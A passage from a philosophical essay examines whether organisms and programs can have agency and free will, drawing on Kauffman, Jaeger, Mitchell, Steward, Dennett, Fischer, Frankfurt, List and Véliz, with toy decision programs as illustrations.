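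Some physicists have proved that no algorithm can answer certain questions about models of matter. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands (2026) point out in *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?* that all of these proofs rely on something infinite, such as unlimited precision. The proofs show that the models are undecidable, but they don't show that nature is.

Lucas used his result to defend free will against determinism in *The Freedom of the Will* (1970). Even if the argument worked, it would be an odd defence, because seeing that G(F) is true is not much like making a free choice. A mathematician who understands a proof cannot choose to find it unconvincing. Penrose also accepts that a process could be non-computable and still completely determined.

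### Uses that no list contains

Stuart Kauffman, who thinks that a mind in a classical machine would have nothing to do, has another argument against computation. He developed it with the computer scientist Andrea Roli and, in a 2022 paper, also with the biologist Johannes Jaeger. In *What is consciousness?* (2021), Kauffman and Roli ask how many uses a screwdriver has. It can turn screws, open paint tins, scratch backs and wedge doors. Someone could also tie it to a stick, spear fish with it and rent out the spear for a share of the catch. The number of uses is indefinite, and nobody could list them all.

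We also can't deduce one use of an object from another. An engine block makes a good paperweight, and its corners can crack coconuts, but the first fact does not imply the second. Kauffman and Roli argue that a program can deduce only what follows from the properties and rules it already has, so it can never find a really new use. They conclude that life and mind are not algorithms, because organisms find new uses all the time.

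However, a program could discover a new use for an object without being given a list of uses. Suppose that a program has no concept of a wedge but can calculate how solid objects push against one another. It could place a simulated screwdriver under a simulated door and find that the door stays shut. It would deduce this use from the screwdriver's shape and stiffness, not from the screwdriver's other uses. Kauffman and Roli accept that a program could find the coconut trick if it knew that the block had hard, sharp corners and that such corners break things like coconuts. They object that someone has to supply those facts in advance. But a program could work out a very large number of uses from a few general facts about solid objects, and animals also start with evolved eyes and brains that pick out edges and surfaces.

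They also consider a robot that learns by trial and error. To crack a coconut, it might have to turn the engine block by 40 degrees, tip it by 24 degrees and drive the coconut against one corner, and none of the early steps would show that it was getting closer. They conclude that such a robot would succeed only rarely and very slowly. But if a robot running a program can find a new use, then computation can find new uses, and the disagreement is about speed. *World Models and Predictive Coding for Cognitive and Developmental Robotics* (2023) describes robots that learn what they can do with objects by modelling how their actions would change the world. A robot with such a model doesn't have to search blindly, although these systems still had difficulty extracting useful categories from raw sensor data.

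Kauffman and Roli also argue that no classical system could model possible uses. They reason that something can be possibly true and possibly false without contradiction, but not both true and false, and that classical systems are never in contradictory states. Here they confuse a representation with what it represents. McCarthy's greedy John can have a theory on which he might get $1 million or $2 million without being in two states at once. Kauffman and Roli conclude that the brain must be partly quantum, and their evidence includes reports of telepathy, precognition and random-number generators that behaved oddly around events such as Nelson Mandela's death. Few scientists accept such evidence, and the argument would be stronger without it.

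### Organisms that make themselves

Before an organism can solve a problem, it has to pick out what matters from everything around it. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) argue in *Naturalizing relevance realization* that no algorithm can fully capture how organisms do this. If an organism did it by following a rule, it would first have to know which features to apply the rule to, which would require another rule, and so on without end. Jaeger and colleagues think programs avoid this regress only because a programmer has already decided what counts as a feature and a goal, whereas organisms have no programmer.

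But the regress arises only for a creature that has to work out what is relevant. The bacterium has sugar receptors because cells with them left more descendants, not because it examined everything in the water and concluded that sugar matters. Selection can also shape programs without a programmer choosing the goal, as it did when self-copying programs spread among the random tapes in the Nautilus experiment.

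Jaeger and colleagues make a better point about where goals come from. A cell's enzymes speed up the reactions that make its other parts, including more enzymes. Every working part depends on others the cell makes, which biologists call organisational closure. If the cell stops repairing and replacing its parts, it dies, so some things are good or bad for the cell itself. A thermostat, by contrast, has a target temperature only because someone set it. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that organisms are true agents, and that algorithms and machines are not.

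This explains well why the bacterium has something at stake and the wheeled toy does not, though both follow the same table. But it shows only that agency takes more than running the right computation, not that anything in the cell breaks the rules of a computation. Von Neumann's machine builds a copy of itself by following rules. It does not need food or repair its own parts, so it would not satisfy Jaeger and colleagues, but they give no reason why feeding and repair could not follow rules too. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, take a middle position. They also base agency on self-production, but they describe a self-producing system mathematically, as a network of probabilities that change with the system's history. They call this approach "computationally enactivist". Enactivism is the view that thinking grows out of a living body's efforts to maintain itself.

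Biologists also disagree about whether agency of this kind explains anything. In Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), the philosopher James DiFrisco says that talk of an organism's decisions is just shorthand for a mechanism. He and Richard Gawne have called biological agency "a concept without a research program". The biologist Sonia Sultan answers that organisms' agency is a physical outcome of natural processes that scientists can test for. If a hare dodges left to escape a fox, DiFrisco would explain the dodge by a mechanism that takes in the fox's position and the hare's past experience. Sultan can accept that mechanism and still say that the hare is regulating its own behaviour. Neither view requires the hare to do anything that a computation could not do.

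### Is computation only a description?

Some critics writing in 2026 object to the word "computation" itself. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands discuss the Watt governor, a spinning device that regulates a steam engine. An algorithm could describe what the governor does, but most people would say that it just follows its physical design. They think organisms may likewise not be computations, even though we can model them that way. In *From Maps to Metabolism*, a paper mainly about consciousness, Bishop and Nasuto (2026) argue that the physical facts alone do not settle which states of a system count as distinct or where the system ends. An observer has to decide, so they see computation as a way of describing a system and not as part of the system itself.

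Chalmers's causal test, which the bacterium passed and the warming rock failed, partly answers this, because an observer can choose what to call a system's states but not what those states cause.

Whether organisms compute makes little difference to their agency. If the governor does not compute, physical forces still explain all its movements. If Maria's brain does not compute either, a critic can replace "computation" with "physical process" throughout the argument against agency without weakening it. The threat to agency came mainly from explaining behavior physically, and Bishop and Nasuto, who call their view non-computational physicalism, don't reject such explanations.

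In *Ingressing Minds*, the biologist Michael Levin (2026) finds computational accounts of life insufficient and suggests that non-physical patterns shape physical things. Some of these patterns are like mathematical truths, and others are kinds of minds. He applies this to machines as well as organisms, so he does not rule out a machine having a mind just because someone built it. If he were right, mechanism would be false, but we would still need to know whether a person controls the pattern that shapes them or is controlled by it.

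### Kauffman's search for a responsible free will

Jaeger and colleagues say agency does not depend mainly on randomness or gaps in causation. Other writers think agency requires the past to leave the future open.

Kauffman (2009), in *Physics and Five Problems in the Philosophy of Mind*, looks for this openness where quantum behaviour gives way to classical behaviour. A quantum system can be in a combination of several possible states, which can interfere with one another. In decoherence, the system interacts with its surroundings, loses this interference, and behaves for practical purposes like an ordinary object in one definite state. Kauffman suggests that regions of the brain constantly decohere and then return to a quantum state. The mind would not have to act causally on the brain, because decoherence would change the brain's classical state without being a cause in the usual sense.

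Kauffman sees that quantum chance is not enough for responsibility. In standard quantum mechanics, chance determines which outcome occurs, so a murderer would "just randomly happen to kill the old man in the wheelchair". To get a "responsible free will", Kauffman proposes, more radically, that perhaps no law determines the future state of the mind and brain from their present state, and yet what happens is not random.

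The physical evidence for this is thin, and Kauffman calls a quantum mind an improbable hypothesis. He cites experiments on light-harvesting molecules from photosynthesis, cooled to 77 kelvin, in which quantum effects lasted more than 700 femtoseconds. A nerve impulse takes about a millisecond, which is over a billion times longer. Later studies also traced much of the signal in these experiments to ordinary molecular vibrations.

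The idea of a process that is neither lawful nor random also leaves out how the process is connected to the person's reasons, and responsibility requires such a connection. If the murderer's reasons don't affect the outcome, the murderer has no more control than before, and if they do, we need to know how they affect it.

### Mitchell and the noisy brain

The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell, of Trinity College Dublin, gives a more biological account in his book *Free Agents* (2023). In *Life, agency, and the evolution of free will*, he says that living things keep themselves apart from their surroundings and work to stay organised. This gives even a bacterium the goal of staying alive and a reason to look for food. The bacterium is not aware of its reasons, because evolution has built the right responses into its chemistry. But Mitchell thinks it acts for the sake of the whole organism and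 is not just driven by its parts.

Henry Potter, Mitchell's former doctoral student, works out how indeterminism could give people control. In his thesis, *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency* (2025), some chapters of which he wrote with Mitchell, he argues that the present state of a brain never fully fixes what comes next. Physics leaves a range of possibilities, and the brain's organisation narrows that range. He rejects the usual picture of indeterminism, in which occasional random events occur in an otherwise determined world. Whether physics leaves such a range is contested, since some interpretations of quantum mechanics are fully deterministic.

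Potter illustrates this sort of control with a computer. The electrons obey the laws of physics, but the hardware and the running software restrict where they can go. He rightly finds nothing mysterious in this. But if software can control electrons in this way, being a computation would not prevent an organism from controlling its own parts in the same way.

### Steward on animals

The British philosopher Helen Steward goes further than most libertarians in *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012). They think determinism would rule out free will, but she thinks it would rule out all action, including the actions of many animals. In her view, when a cat jumps onto a wall, the cat *settles* at that moment whether it jumps. If determinism were true, the distant past and the laws of nature would already have settled the matter, leaving nothing for the cat to settle. The cat's body would still rise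 through the air, but the cat would not have done anything. Steward concludes that determinism is false, because cats plainly do things.

The argument depends on what "settle" means. In one sense, something is settled if earlier facts guarantee it, so determinism leaves the cat nothing to settle. In another sense, the cat settles whether it jumps if its seeing the wall and wanting to be on top of it make the difference, which is possible even if determinism is true. Steward would say that this leaves out the animal itself, because events inside the cat, rather than the cat, would cause the jump.

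Steward's conclusion also seems too easy to reach, as Malcolm's did when he ruled out a complete neural theory because people make assertions. Watching a cat should not tell us whether the laws of physics are deterministic. Steward can fairly reply that nobody has discovered that they are, so she is not denying an established fact. But if physicists discovered that the laws are deterministic, most of us would still say that the cat had jumped.

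### Two Marias

All these accounts have to answer the luck objection. Suppose that nothing determined Maria's decision, at noon, to keep the wallet. Then there is a possible world with the same laws and the same past up to noon in which her double decides to hand it in. Until noon, the two women have the same character and upbringing, have thought the same thoughts about the wallet, and have tried equally hard to be honest.

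1. Nothing about Maria before noon differs from anything about her double.
2. So nothing about Maria before noon explains why she kept the wallet rather than handing it in.
3. If nothing about her explains this, then the difference between her and her double is a matter of luck.
4. Nobody deserves blame for a difference that is only a matter of luck.
5. So Maria does not deserve blame for keeping the wallet rather than handing it in.

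Peter van Inwagen reached a similar conclusion by imagining replays. In the version of his argument that Potter and Mitchell discuss, a woman called Jane can't decide between a holiday in Hawaii and one in Colorado, and chooses Hawaii. God then returns the universe to its state a minute earlier and lets it run again, thousands of times. Sometimes Jane picks Hawaii and sometimes Colorado, and the proportions gradually stabilize. Van Inwagen says that after watching 726 replays, we would think the next result was simply due to chance. The philosopher Alfred Mele compares such a decision to a tiny roulette wheel in the agent's head, with larger segments for more probable decisions.

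Libertarians commonly reply that Jane acts for her own reasons either way, since she likes both swimming and hiking. The philosopher Robert Kane adds that the objection must not assume that control means being able to guarantee the outcome in advance, because libertarians deny that free choices need that kind of control. These replies show that Jane's choice is not senseless. But she had the same reasons for liking Hawaii in the replays in which she chose Colorado, so those reasons do not explain why she chose one rather than the other.

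Potter and Mitchell reply that the roulette wheel is a bad model of the brain because its odds are fixed before it spins, whereas Jane works out how much weight to give each reason while she compares the options. Neuroscientists model such decisions as a process in which evidence for several options builds up noisily until one of them reaches a threshold. By the time Jane decides, she has come to favour Hawaii, and that explains her choice.

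They concede that the objection defeats libertarians who want the opposite decision to remain possible until the last instant. If Jane has firmly decided on Hawaii, suddenly choosing Colorado would be irrational, and nobody should want that kind of freedom. She has the more sensible power to keep thinking and perhaps change her mind later.

This is a better account of deciding, but it only moves the luck earlier. Jane could have a double who is identical to her when they start deliberating. Over the next hour, Jane comes to give more weight to swimming, and her double to hiking. Nothing about either of them before they began to differ explains why they did. Jane has no more control over a hundred small differences due to noise than she would over one large difference.

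Potter and Mitchell would rightly say that noisy control is still control, as when a skilled archer hits the target but not the exact centre. But the archer hits the target because of skill, and the noise makes the arrow miss the centre. Jane's control likewise comes from weighing reasons, which she could do just as well if her brain were determined.

### Chance supplies the options and the agent selects

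Some philosophers try to keep chance out of the decision itself. In two-stage models of choice, which go back at least to William James in 1884, chance affects which options come to mind, and the agent then chooses among them based on their own values. Daniel Dennett described a version in 1978, although he did not think free will depended on real indeterminism. Mitchell also draws on this idea.

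Organisms do seem to use noise. Azadi's *Naturalizing Free Will* gives two examples. Some animals search for food along partly random paths, and random differences in gene activity help some cells in a population survive a change in conditions. An animal that always tried the same thing would miss opportunities, so it helps to have a source of variety and a good way of choosing among the options it produces.

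The model gives a more attractive result in Maria's case than a coin toss at noon would. Suppose the thought that the owner may need the money for rent happens to occur to Maria's double but not to Maria. The double hands the wallet in because she cares about that, and Maria keeps it because the thought never came to her. Each selects the option that fits her values, given what she has thought of. But whether the thought came to her was luck, and from then on her values determined what she would do. This will not satisfy a libertarian who wants her to be able to choose either way at that point.

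A computation can contain the same two stages. Suppose a program has to decide what to do with a lost wallet. It stores four possible actions and can calculate how well each would serve its aims: 8 for handing the wallet in, 6 for asking in a nearby shop, 5 for keeping it and 2 for leaving it where it is. A source of random digits picks two of the actions for consideration, and the program selects the one with the higher score.

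| Run | Options that chance supplies | Scores | Action selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep it; leave it | 5 and 2 | Keep it |
| 2 | Keep it; hand it in | 5 and 8 | Hand it in |
| 3 | Ask in a shop; leave it | 6 and 2 | Ask in a shop |

The program is far simpler than a person, but chance and selection have the same roles in it as in the two-stage model. If those roles are enough to make people free, a randomised computation can be free in the same way. Otherwise, the two-stage model omits something that freedom requires.

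If the random digits came instead from a list printed years ago that happened to contain the same digits, all three runs would come out as before. The program would select just as well, although its future would no longer be open. Real chance is useful when a rival might predict the digits, but it does not improve the selection.

### What a non-computable step would add

Suppose that no Turing machine could carry out one step in Maria's decision. If that step is selecting among her options, she might weigh them by a function that no program can compute. The function still gives one result for each set of options and values. So if nothing else in her decision is left to chance, the past and the laws of nature fix what she does, and van Inwagen's consequence argument applies to her just as it would to a computation.

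The non-computable step could instead be the one that supplies the options. Ordinary chance already provides something non-computable, since a fair coin tossed forever would almost certainly produce a sequence that no program could generate. But nobody thinks this gives the coin, or anyone who relies on it, more control.

If Lucas and Penrose were right, a non-computable step would let Maria see mathematical truths that no program could reach. Perhaps a similar ability would help her understand other people's needs and make wiser choices. But she could understand what the wallet's owner needed and still keep the wallet. If her double had exactly the same thoughts and handed it in, the extra understanding would not explain why they acted differently.

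## What kind of agency can a computational organism have?

A random or non-computable step would not have given Maria more control over what she did with the wallet. Compatibilists think she had control anyway, because of how the parts of her brain and body work together. They disagree about which features of that organisation matter and how much of it a creature needs.

Daniel Dennett writes in *Freedom Evolves* (2003) that "we are each made of mindless robots and nothing else." The robots are cells, roughly a hundred trillion in each person, and their limited goals have almost nothing to do with the person's own. Dennett thinks some people are generous and others ruthless because of how their cells are organised, not because of differences in their souls.

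A whole can have abilities that its parts lack, as some people can play chess even though no neuron can. Dennett thinks freedom developed gradually, because creatures that could foresee and avoid trouble did better than those that couldn't. He told Publishers Weekly (2003) that learning from experience, family and friends is ultimately an evolutionary process too, so evolution can help explain how a person develops into a moral agent.

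Critics can accept all this and still say that an evolved creature only does what earlier causes make it do. Dennett (2019), in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, replies that causing something is different from controlling it, and mentions remote control and ballistic flight as examples. The laws of physics might determine every metre of the flight of a thrown stone, a drone that a pilot flies by radio, and a drone that flies itself home through gusty wind by checking its position and correcting its course. But nobody controls the stone once it has left the thrower's hand, the pilot controls the radio-controlled drone, and the self-flying drone controls itself. The distant past helped cause all three flights but controlled none of them, since it had no goal and corrected no errors.

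Dennett (2017), in *Response to De Caro, Lavazza, Lemos, and Pereboom*, asks readers to think of themselves as drones with onboard control. The drone did not build its own controls, but Dennett points out that no controller can control everything, including all of its own controls. If this limit disqualified a system from having control, nothing would control anything. He adds that determinism makes control easier, because random disturbances tend to interfere with a controller's goals.

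Self-control doesn't require constant attention. Dennett describes a factory worker who handcuffs herself to safety levers, which jerk her hands out of the way whenever she feeds metal into a punch press. She may have decided to do this weeks ago and never thought about it since, but she is still keeping her hands safe on purpose.

This is a good answer to the claim that a creature has no control if its behavior is determined. But the self-flying drone also has control in this sense, and it can't consider whether the trip is worth making, so a person's agency must involve more than this kind of control.

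### What the same process would do given other reasons

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed a more demanding test. Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, introduces it with two cars. In an ordinary car, he turns right but could have turned left. The other car has a hidden steering fault that would make it go right even if he tried to turn left. He turns right because he wants to, and the steering works normally when he does. Fischer says he has *guidance control* of both cars, because he steers them, but *regulative control* only of the ordinary car, because he could have made it go left. He thinks moral responsibility requires guidance control but not regulative control.

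The driver of the faulty car really does steer it, unlike the child with the toy steering wheel. To make the difference exact, Fischer and Ravizza say that an agent has guidance control of an act if it comes from the agent's own *moderately reasons-responsive mechanism*. By "mechanism" they mean only the way an act comes about, such as ordinary deliberation, a reflex or hypnosis. One can apply the test as follows:

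1. Identify the kind of process that actually led to the act.
2. Imagine the same kind of process in other situations, where there is a good enough reason to do something else.
3. Ask whether the agent would recognise such reasons, including some moral ones, in an understandable pattern.
4. Ask whether there is at least one such situation in which the agent would act on the reason.

Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, explain the third step with a concert ticket that you buy for $50. You should be able to see that $5 million would be too much. But if you could see this and not see that $6 million would also be too much, the pattern of your judgments would make no sense, and there would be reason to doubt that you were responsible for buying the ticket.

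Maria kept the wallet after ordinary deliberation. She passes the test if she would have seen a child's photograph in the wallet as a reason to hand it in, and would have handed it in had the owner been searching the pavement in tears. A man with an irresistible compulsion to keep things might recognise the same reasons but never act on them, so he fails. Adding Black's device to Maria's brain doesn't change her result, because if the device took over, her act would no longer come from ordinary deliberation. The test therefore gives a plausible result in the case that caused trouble for accounts based on alternatives.

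A computation can pass this test. We keep the program the same, change the inputs that give it reasons, and see whether its output changes appropriately. Whether the program is deterministic makes no difference. Fischer sees this as an advantage, since he doesn't think our status as agents should "hang on a thread". He would not stop regarding people as responsible if physicists found that some law held with a probability of 100 per cent rather than 99.

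The fourth step is too easy to satisfy. Fischer and Ravizza require only one situation in which the agent acts on a reason, because they think a process that can react to at least one reason can react to all of them. But a compulsive shoplifter might stop if the shop were on fire and still be unable to act on the reason that stealing is wrong. Todd and Tognazzini note that many commentators have criticised this part of the theory.

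They find a similar problem with the third step. Imagine that Tony slaps you to amuse a friend. He can see that other people's pain is a reason not to slap them but, strangely, cannot see that yours is. If the pattern allows one such exception, the theory implies that he has the control needed for responsibility when he slaps you, although he could not have recognised the reason against it. If the pattern doesn't allow it, he is not responsible for slapping Jessica either, although he knows perfectly well why he shouldn't. Todd and Tognazzini suggest that a responsible agent must have been able to recognise the reason that actually counted against the act. This seems right. For Maria to be responsible, she must not only respond to reasons in general but also have been able to see that the owner would want the money back.

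### Wanting what one wants to want

Responding to reasons mostly concerns how someone deals with the world. Harry Frankfurt, who invented the case of the neurosurgeon, thought free will also depends on how people regard their own desires. His 1971 essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" distinguishes first-order desires, such as wanting a biscuit, from second-order desires, such as wanting not to want it. Someone has what he called a *second-order volition* when they want a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act. An MIT OpenCourseWare handout gives the example of wanting to want to concentrate on one's work.

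Frankfurt's main examples are three drug addicts. The unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to abstain, and he wants the desire to abstain to win. When he takes the drug, he acts on a desire that he rejects. The willing addict is glad to have his craving. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory* explains that if the craving weakened, he would do whatever was necessary to get it back. The third addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has conflicting desires but doesn't care which of them wins. Levine's *freedom of the will or freedom from the will?* quotes the view that people have free will if they are "free to want what [they want] to want". The wanton has no preference about what to want, so there is none for his will to match.

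Fischer and Frankfurt would treat the willing addict differently. The addict would take the drug whatever reasons anyone gave him, so his craving fails Fischer's test of reasons-responsiveness. But he approves of the craving, and Frankfurt thought he takes the drug of his own free will. Approval seems to matter, since we would feel sorrier for the unwilling addict. It can't be all that matters, though, because someone can approve of a desire they couldn't resist if they changed their mind.

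Frankfurt also needs to explain why a desire about a desire represents the person better than the craving does, since both are desires. One answer is that a higher self does the approving, but that self would seem to be a little person inside the head whose own freedom needs explaining. In *Neurocognitive free will*, Hills (2019) argues that a brain can control itself without one. For example, someone making coffee who finds that there is no milk can keep that goal in mind while considering whether to go to the shop or drink it black. Parts of the prefrontal cortex are active when people hold on to a main goal while working through smaller ones. Hills also thinks conscious effort can change the unconscious processes that influence it, much as enzymes can regulate the genes that encode them.

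A program could have this structure too. It might record which of its goals usually determine what it does, and give less weight to one that keeps disrupting its longer plans. This shows that a system can regulate its own motives through computation alone, though it would not show that the program cared about its goals.

### Four ingredients of free will

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who holds that everything alive is a computer, says what kind of computation free will might be. Antikythera's *Many Worlds*, a chapter of his book, discusses the film *Before Sunrise*, in which Jesse and Céline meet on a train, spend a night in Vienna and agree to meet again on the same platform in six months. No physicist could predict from their molecules whether they will be there, because tiny differences in their bodies and surroundings would soon grow into large ones. But in the days before mobile phones, people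 often made such plans and kept them. Agüera y Arcas thinks they could do so because of four things:

1. *A model of oneself.* People can work out what someone else will think and do, and Jesse can apply the same ability to himself. He can foresee that in about five months he will need to book a flight.
2. *Randomness.* To imagine how things might go, his brain has to generate different possibilities.
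3. *Sensitivity to faint signals.* The circuits in his brain respond strongly to slight differences, so a thought as faint as a whisper can change what his whole body does.
4. *Selection.* He compares the futures he imagines. Missing his flight home would leave him stranded and broke, so he stops exploring that future and plans how to get to the airport.

Agüera y Arcas compares this to a fast version of evolution in imaginary worlds. It resembles the two-stage models of choice, but adds the model of oneself and the sensitivity. Sensitivity makes control possible, though it may seem to threaten control because it also lets a random flicker determine whether a cockroach dodges left or right. A driver can turn a heavy lorry with one hand because power steering amplifies small movements, and Jesse can get onto a plane because his brain amplifies the decision to go.

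The account also explains many familiar excuses. Prisoners have few futures to choose from, reflexes involve no comparison, small children and drunk people model themselves badly, and people with delusions model the world badly. Agüera y Arcas says that free will is absent or impaired in all these cases.

Randomness is the ingredient most open to doubt, because a fixed list of digits could supply the options just as well. People's ability to adjust how varied their behaviour is matters more, and Hills has some evidence that they can do this. In experiments where people make up random sequences of numbers, the sequences become more predictable if they have to do a demanding memory task at the same time. This suggests that producing variety takes conscious effort, but it doesn't show that the variety comes from real chance.

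Agüera y Arcas also answers the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer, who observed that people can do what they will but cannot will what they will. If you find blue cheese disgusting but decide to try it with an open mind, and you end up liking it, you have changed what you will want in future. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks our desires are fixed. However, you decided to try the cheese either for a reason you already had or, as Agüera y Arcas allows, on a whim, and you didn't choose that reason or whim in the same way.

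### A reflex-driven car and a planner

Another chapter, Antikythera's *Other Minds*, shows what selection adds through the example of DAVE-2, an experimental self-driving car that Nvidia presented in 2016. Its neural network took in images from a forward-facing camera and output a steering wheel position. The network learned from recordings of people driving, but the engineers left out turns and lane changes. On the road, a human driver took over for those manoeuvres.

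At a T-junction, a car like this would presumably follow whichever road was straighter. If the junction and the car's network were both perfectly symmetrical, the car would steer straight ahead and run off the road. A little noise would break the tie, but the car would still have no reason to go one way or the other.

Now imagine a second car with a map and a destination, which estimates how long each route will take and chooses the quickest. Suppose the left-hand road at the junction happens to be slightly straighter:

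| Situation | Reflex-driven car | Planning car |
|---|---|---|
| The station is 8 minutes away by the left road and 12 by the right | Left | Left |
| A traffic report says that the left road is closed further on | Left | Right |
| The passenger asks for the hospital, 5 minutes away by the right road | Left | Right |

In the first row, an observer could not tell the cars apart. The other two rows apply Fischer's kind of test by changing the reasons while keeping each car's way of deciding the same. Only the planning car goes left *because* that is the way to the station. Both cars are computations and both could be fully deterministic, so neither fact explains the difference between them.

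The planning car still lacks much of what Jesse has. So does AlphaGo, the program that played the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo searches many moves ahead, but it starts its search afresh after each move, with no memory of its earlier plans. It doesn't learn during a game, and it has no model of its opponent or itself.

The jumping spider *Portia*, at most about a centimetre long, hunts other spiders, some of them twice its size. It may take a detour of up to an hour, during which it moves away from its prey and loses sight of it. Agüera y Arcas argues that to do this, the spider must keep track of its surroundings, its own hunger and whether the prey has noticed it. He sees no reason in principle why an artificial neural network couldn't do the same.

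### Sleepwalkers, bacteria, apes and adults

Christian List combines several of these ideas in a general test. For List, someone or something has free will if it meets three conditions:

- *Intentional agency*: it acts towards goals because of states such as beliefs and desires.
- *Alternative possibilities*: it has different courses of action to choose from, given its situation as an agent.
- *Causal control*: its beliefs, desires and intentions are the difference-making causes of what it does.

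Here is how four cases fare:

| Case | Intentional agency | Alternative possibilities | Causal control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sleepwalker knocks over a lamp | Not at work in this movement | None that the person is choosing between | No |
| A bacterium looks for sugar | Very slight at most | It may tumble or swim on, but it does not compare the two | Slight: its memory affects how often it tumbles |
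| An ape plans how to get food | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A competent adult signs a contract | Yes, with aims that may reach decades ahead | Yes, and many more | Yes |

A sleepwalker is usually a competent adult, but their beliefs and wishes are not directing their movements, so a sleepwalker who knocks over their own lamp would have done so however much they loved it.

The bacterium is harder to classify. The four-line table for its tumbling explains its behaviour just as well as saying that it "believes" the sugar is running out and "wants" more. Farnsworth (2018), in *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified*, proposes counting the levels at which a system directs itself. A system directed entirely by outside forces scores 0. *E. coli* scores 1 because its next action depends partly on information it carries, but it inherited its settings. A creature that has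 also learned some of its settings scores 2. To score higher, it needs features such as memory, a way of selecting actions and a model of itself. The scores are rough, but they distinguish systems that only follow rules from those that also helped make them.

List thinks great apes and other primates plausibly meet all three conditions. Other animals also show evidence of planning. Some neurons in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, fire when an animal is in a particular place. Hills reports that researchers now routinely see these neurons replay patterns from past experience while an animal is awake and about to make a decision. The recordings suggest that the animal considers where it could go, but they don't by themselves prove that its choice depends on the replay.

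List allows each condition to hold to a greater or lesser extent, so free will can come in degrees. Dennett argues that it doesn't need a definite starting point. He points to the evolution of mammals from reptiles, in which no mother and child were ever different enough for one to be a reptile and the other a mammal, even though mammals are not reptiles.

### Is this free will in name only?

The biologist Jerry Coyne thinks such accounts apply the term "free will" to something that isn't free will. In *Dan Dennett and Sean Carroll on illusions, consciousness, free will* (Why Evolution Is True, 2020), he considers someone who signs a mortgage because their family wants the house, and doubts that the person is really in control. He says different factors coerce people into different actions, and that even a brain weighing its options is undergoing "neural coercion" rather than choosing.

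This uses the word "coercion" too broadly. If someone signs because a gangster has threatened their children, the gangster's will has replaced theirs. That doesn't happen when they sign after comparing prices and deciding that they like the garden, because the comparing and liking are theirs. Calling both cases coercion hides a difference that matters a great deal to the person signing. Dennett describes the mistake this way: "If you make yourself really small, you can externalize virtually everything." Someone who says "my brain made me do it" makes this mistake by treating their brain as something separate from themselves.

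Critics often call compatibilist free will watered down because it gives up the ability to do otherwise. List tries to avoid this charge in a different way, by keeping that ability as one of his conditions. He cites research by Carstensen and colleagues suggesting that people picture a free choice as a fork in the road. But the title of their paper, *Dualists and physicalists agree, free will is incompatible with determinism*, is awkward for him. He can reply that the participants wanted a fork at the level of decisions, where his theory provides one, but they may well have wanted one in the physics too.

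Part of this dispute is about the term "free will". In the abstract of a talk, CMU Humanists' *Carl Sagan Fest, featuring Daniel Dennett* (2018), Dennett proposes to set the term aside and discuss autonomy, which he describes as a powerful kind of self-control. Coyne can hardly deny that people have autonomy in this sense, since he agrees that their brains weigh outcomes. If he thinks people never deserve blame, he needs a further argument that blame requires something else.

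### Does the account let in too much?

If agency depends on organisation, a program organised in the right way would have it. Some people take this as a reason to reject the account. In a letter to Times Higher Education replying to Dennett, one reader argued that free will could never evolve in robots, because a robot's next state follows automatically from its current state and inputs. The reader claimed a measure of freedom but said the computer used to write the letter had no choice. That is surely true of a word processor, which doesn't compare possible actions in light of its goals, but it doesn't follow that no program could.

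List accepts that a program could have free will. Quoting Dennett's remark about mindless robots, he argues that if mechanical parts ruled out free will, people would not have it either. He applies the same three conditions to programs as to people and animals, and leaves open whether any existing program meets them. On his view, the free will would belong to the whole system that the computer runs rather than to the physical computer, just as it belongs to a person rather than to a brain. He also thinks that companies and other organised groups arguably qualify, and that his conditions don't require consciousness.

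List tries to exclude very simple systems. He would attribute free will only where treating something as a chooser explains its behaviour clearly better than not doing so. A thermostat doesn't qualify because its wiring explains everything it does, even though one could say that it "chooses" to turn on the heating because it "believes" the room is too cold. He says much the same about a chess computer, since a rule that assigns a next position to every position on the board could replace all talk of goals.

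List's denial of free will to a chess computer is doubtful. A rule that gave the program's moves would be far too long to write out, and List admits that stating it might require mentioning the program's goal. The program can also meet his third condition, because its registering a threat to its queen can be the difference-making cause of its move. It would fit his view better to say that the program has a very small and specialised amount of free will. His criterion also seems to make free will depend on how good we are at explaining things, so that a creature might lose it when scientists found a simpler theory. List replies that a successful explanation is only evidence of a capacity, as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive.

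List denies that free will is enough for moral responsibility, which makes it much easier to accept that programs could have free will. A responsible agent must also be capable of moral thinking, which non-human animals largely lack. A chimpanzee that steals a banana may have chosen to do so, but it doesn't deserve moral blame.

The philosopher Carissa Véliz argues in *Moral zombies* (2021) that moral agency requires feeling as well as moral thinking. She imagines creatures that behave exactly like people but feel nothing. A moral zombie could give to charity or betray a friend without sympathy or guilt. She argues that it could not be a moral agent because nobody can understand what it means to hurt someone without knowing what pain is like. If you asked a zombie to stop standing on your foot because it was hurting you, the zombie would move, but your pain would probably not be its reason.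 She thinks algorithms are in the same position, so a robot that carries someone's heavy shopping is only following an instruction.

A critic might say that anything that responds to moral reasons in every way people do is a moral agent. Véliz replies that programs follow substitutes for moral reasons. For example, a robot programmed never to make people cry would refuse to vaccinate children. This shows that a crude rule fails, not that every program must rely on crude rules. Her claim that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it reasons is out of date, since current language models often change what they do when given an argument. She also worries that if we blamed algorithms, the people who designed and used them would escape blame. That is a good reason to keep holding designers responsible, but it doesn't settle whether a program could be responsible as well.

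Véliz's main point is harder to dismiss. By definition, a moral zombie would pass every test of how it responds to reasons, so if feeling is necessary for responsibility, no such test can be sufficient. This does not count against a computational account of people, because people do feel pain, whatever kind of process produces it. The ability to feel pain is not sufficient for responsibility either. Psychopaths can certainly feel pain, but Véliz mentions that they don't feel remorse or sympathy, even though they may be highly intelligent.

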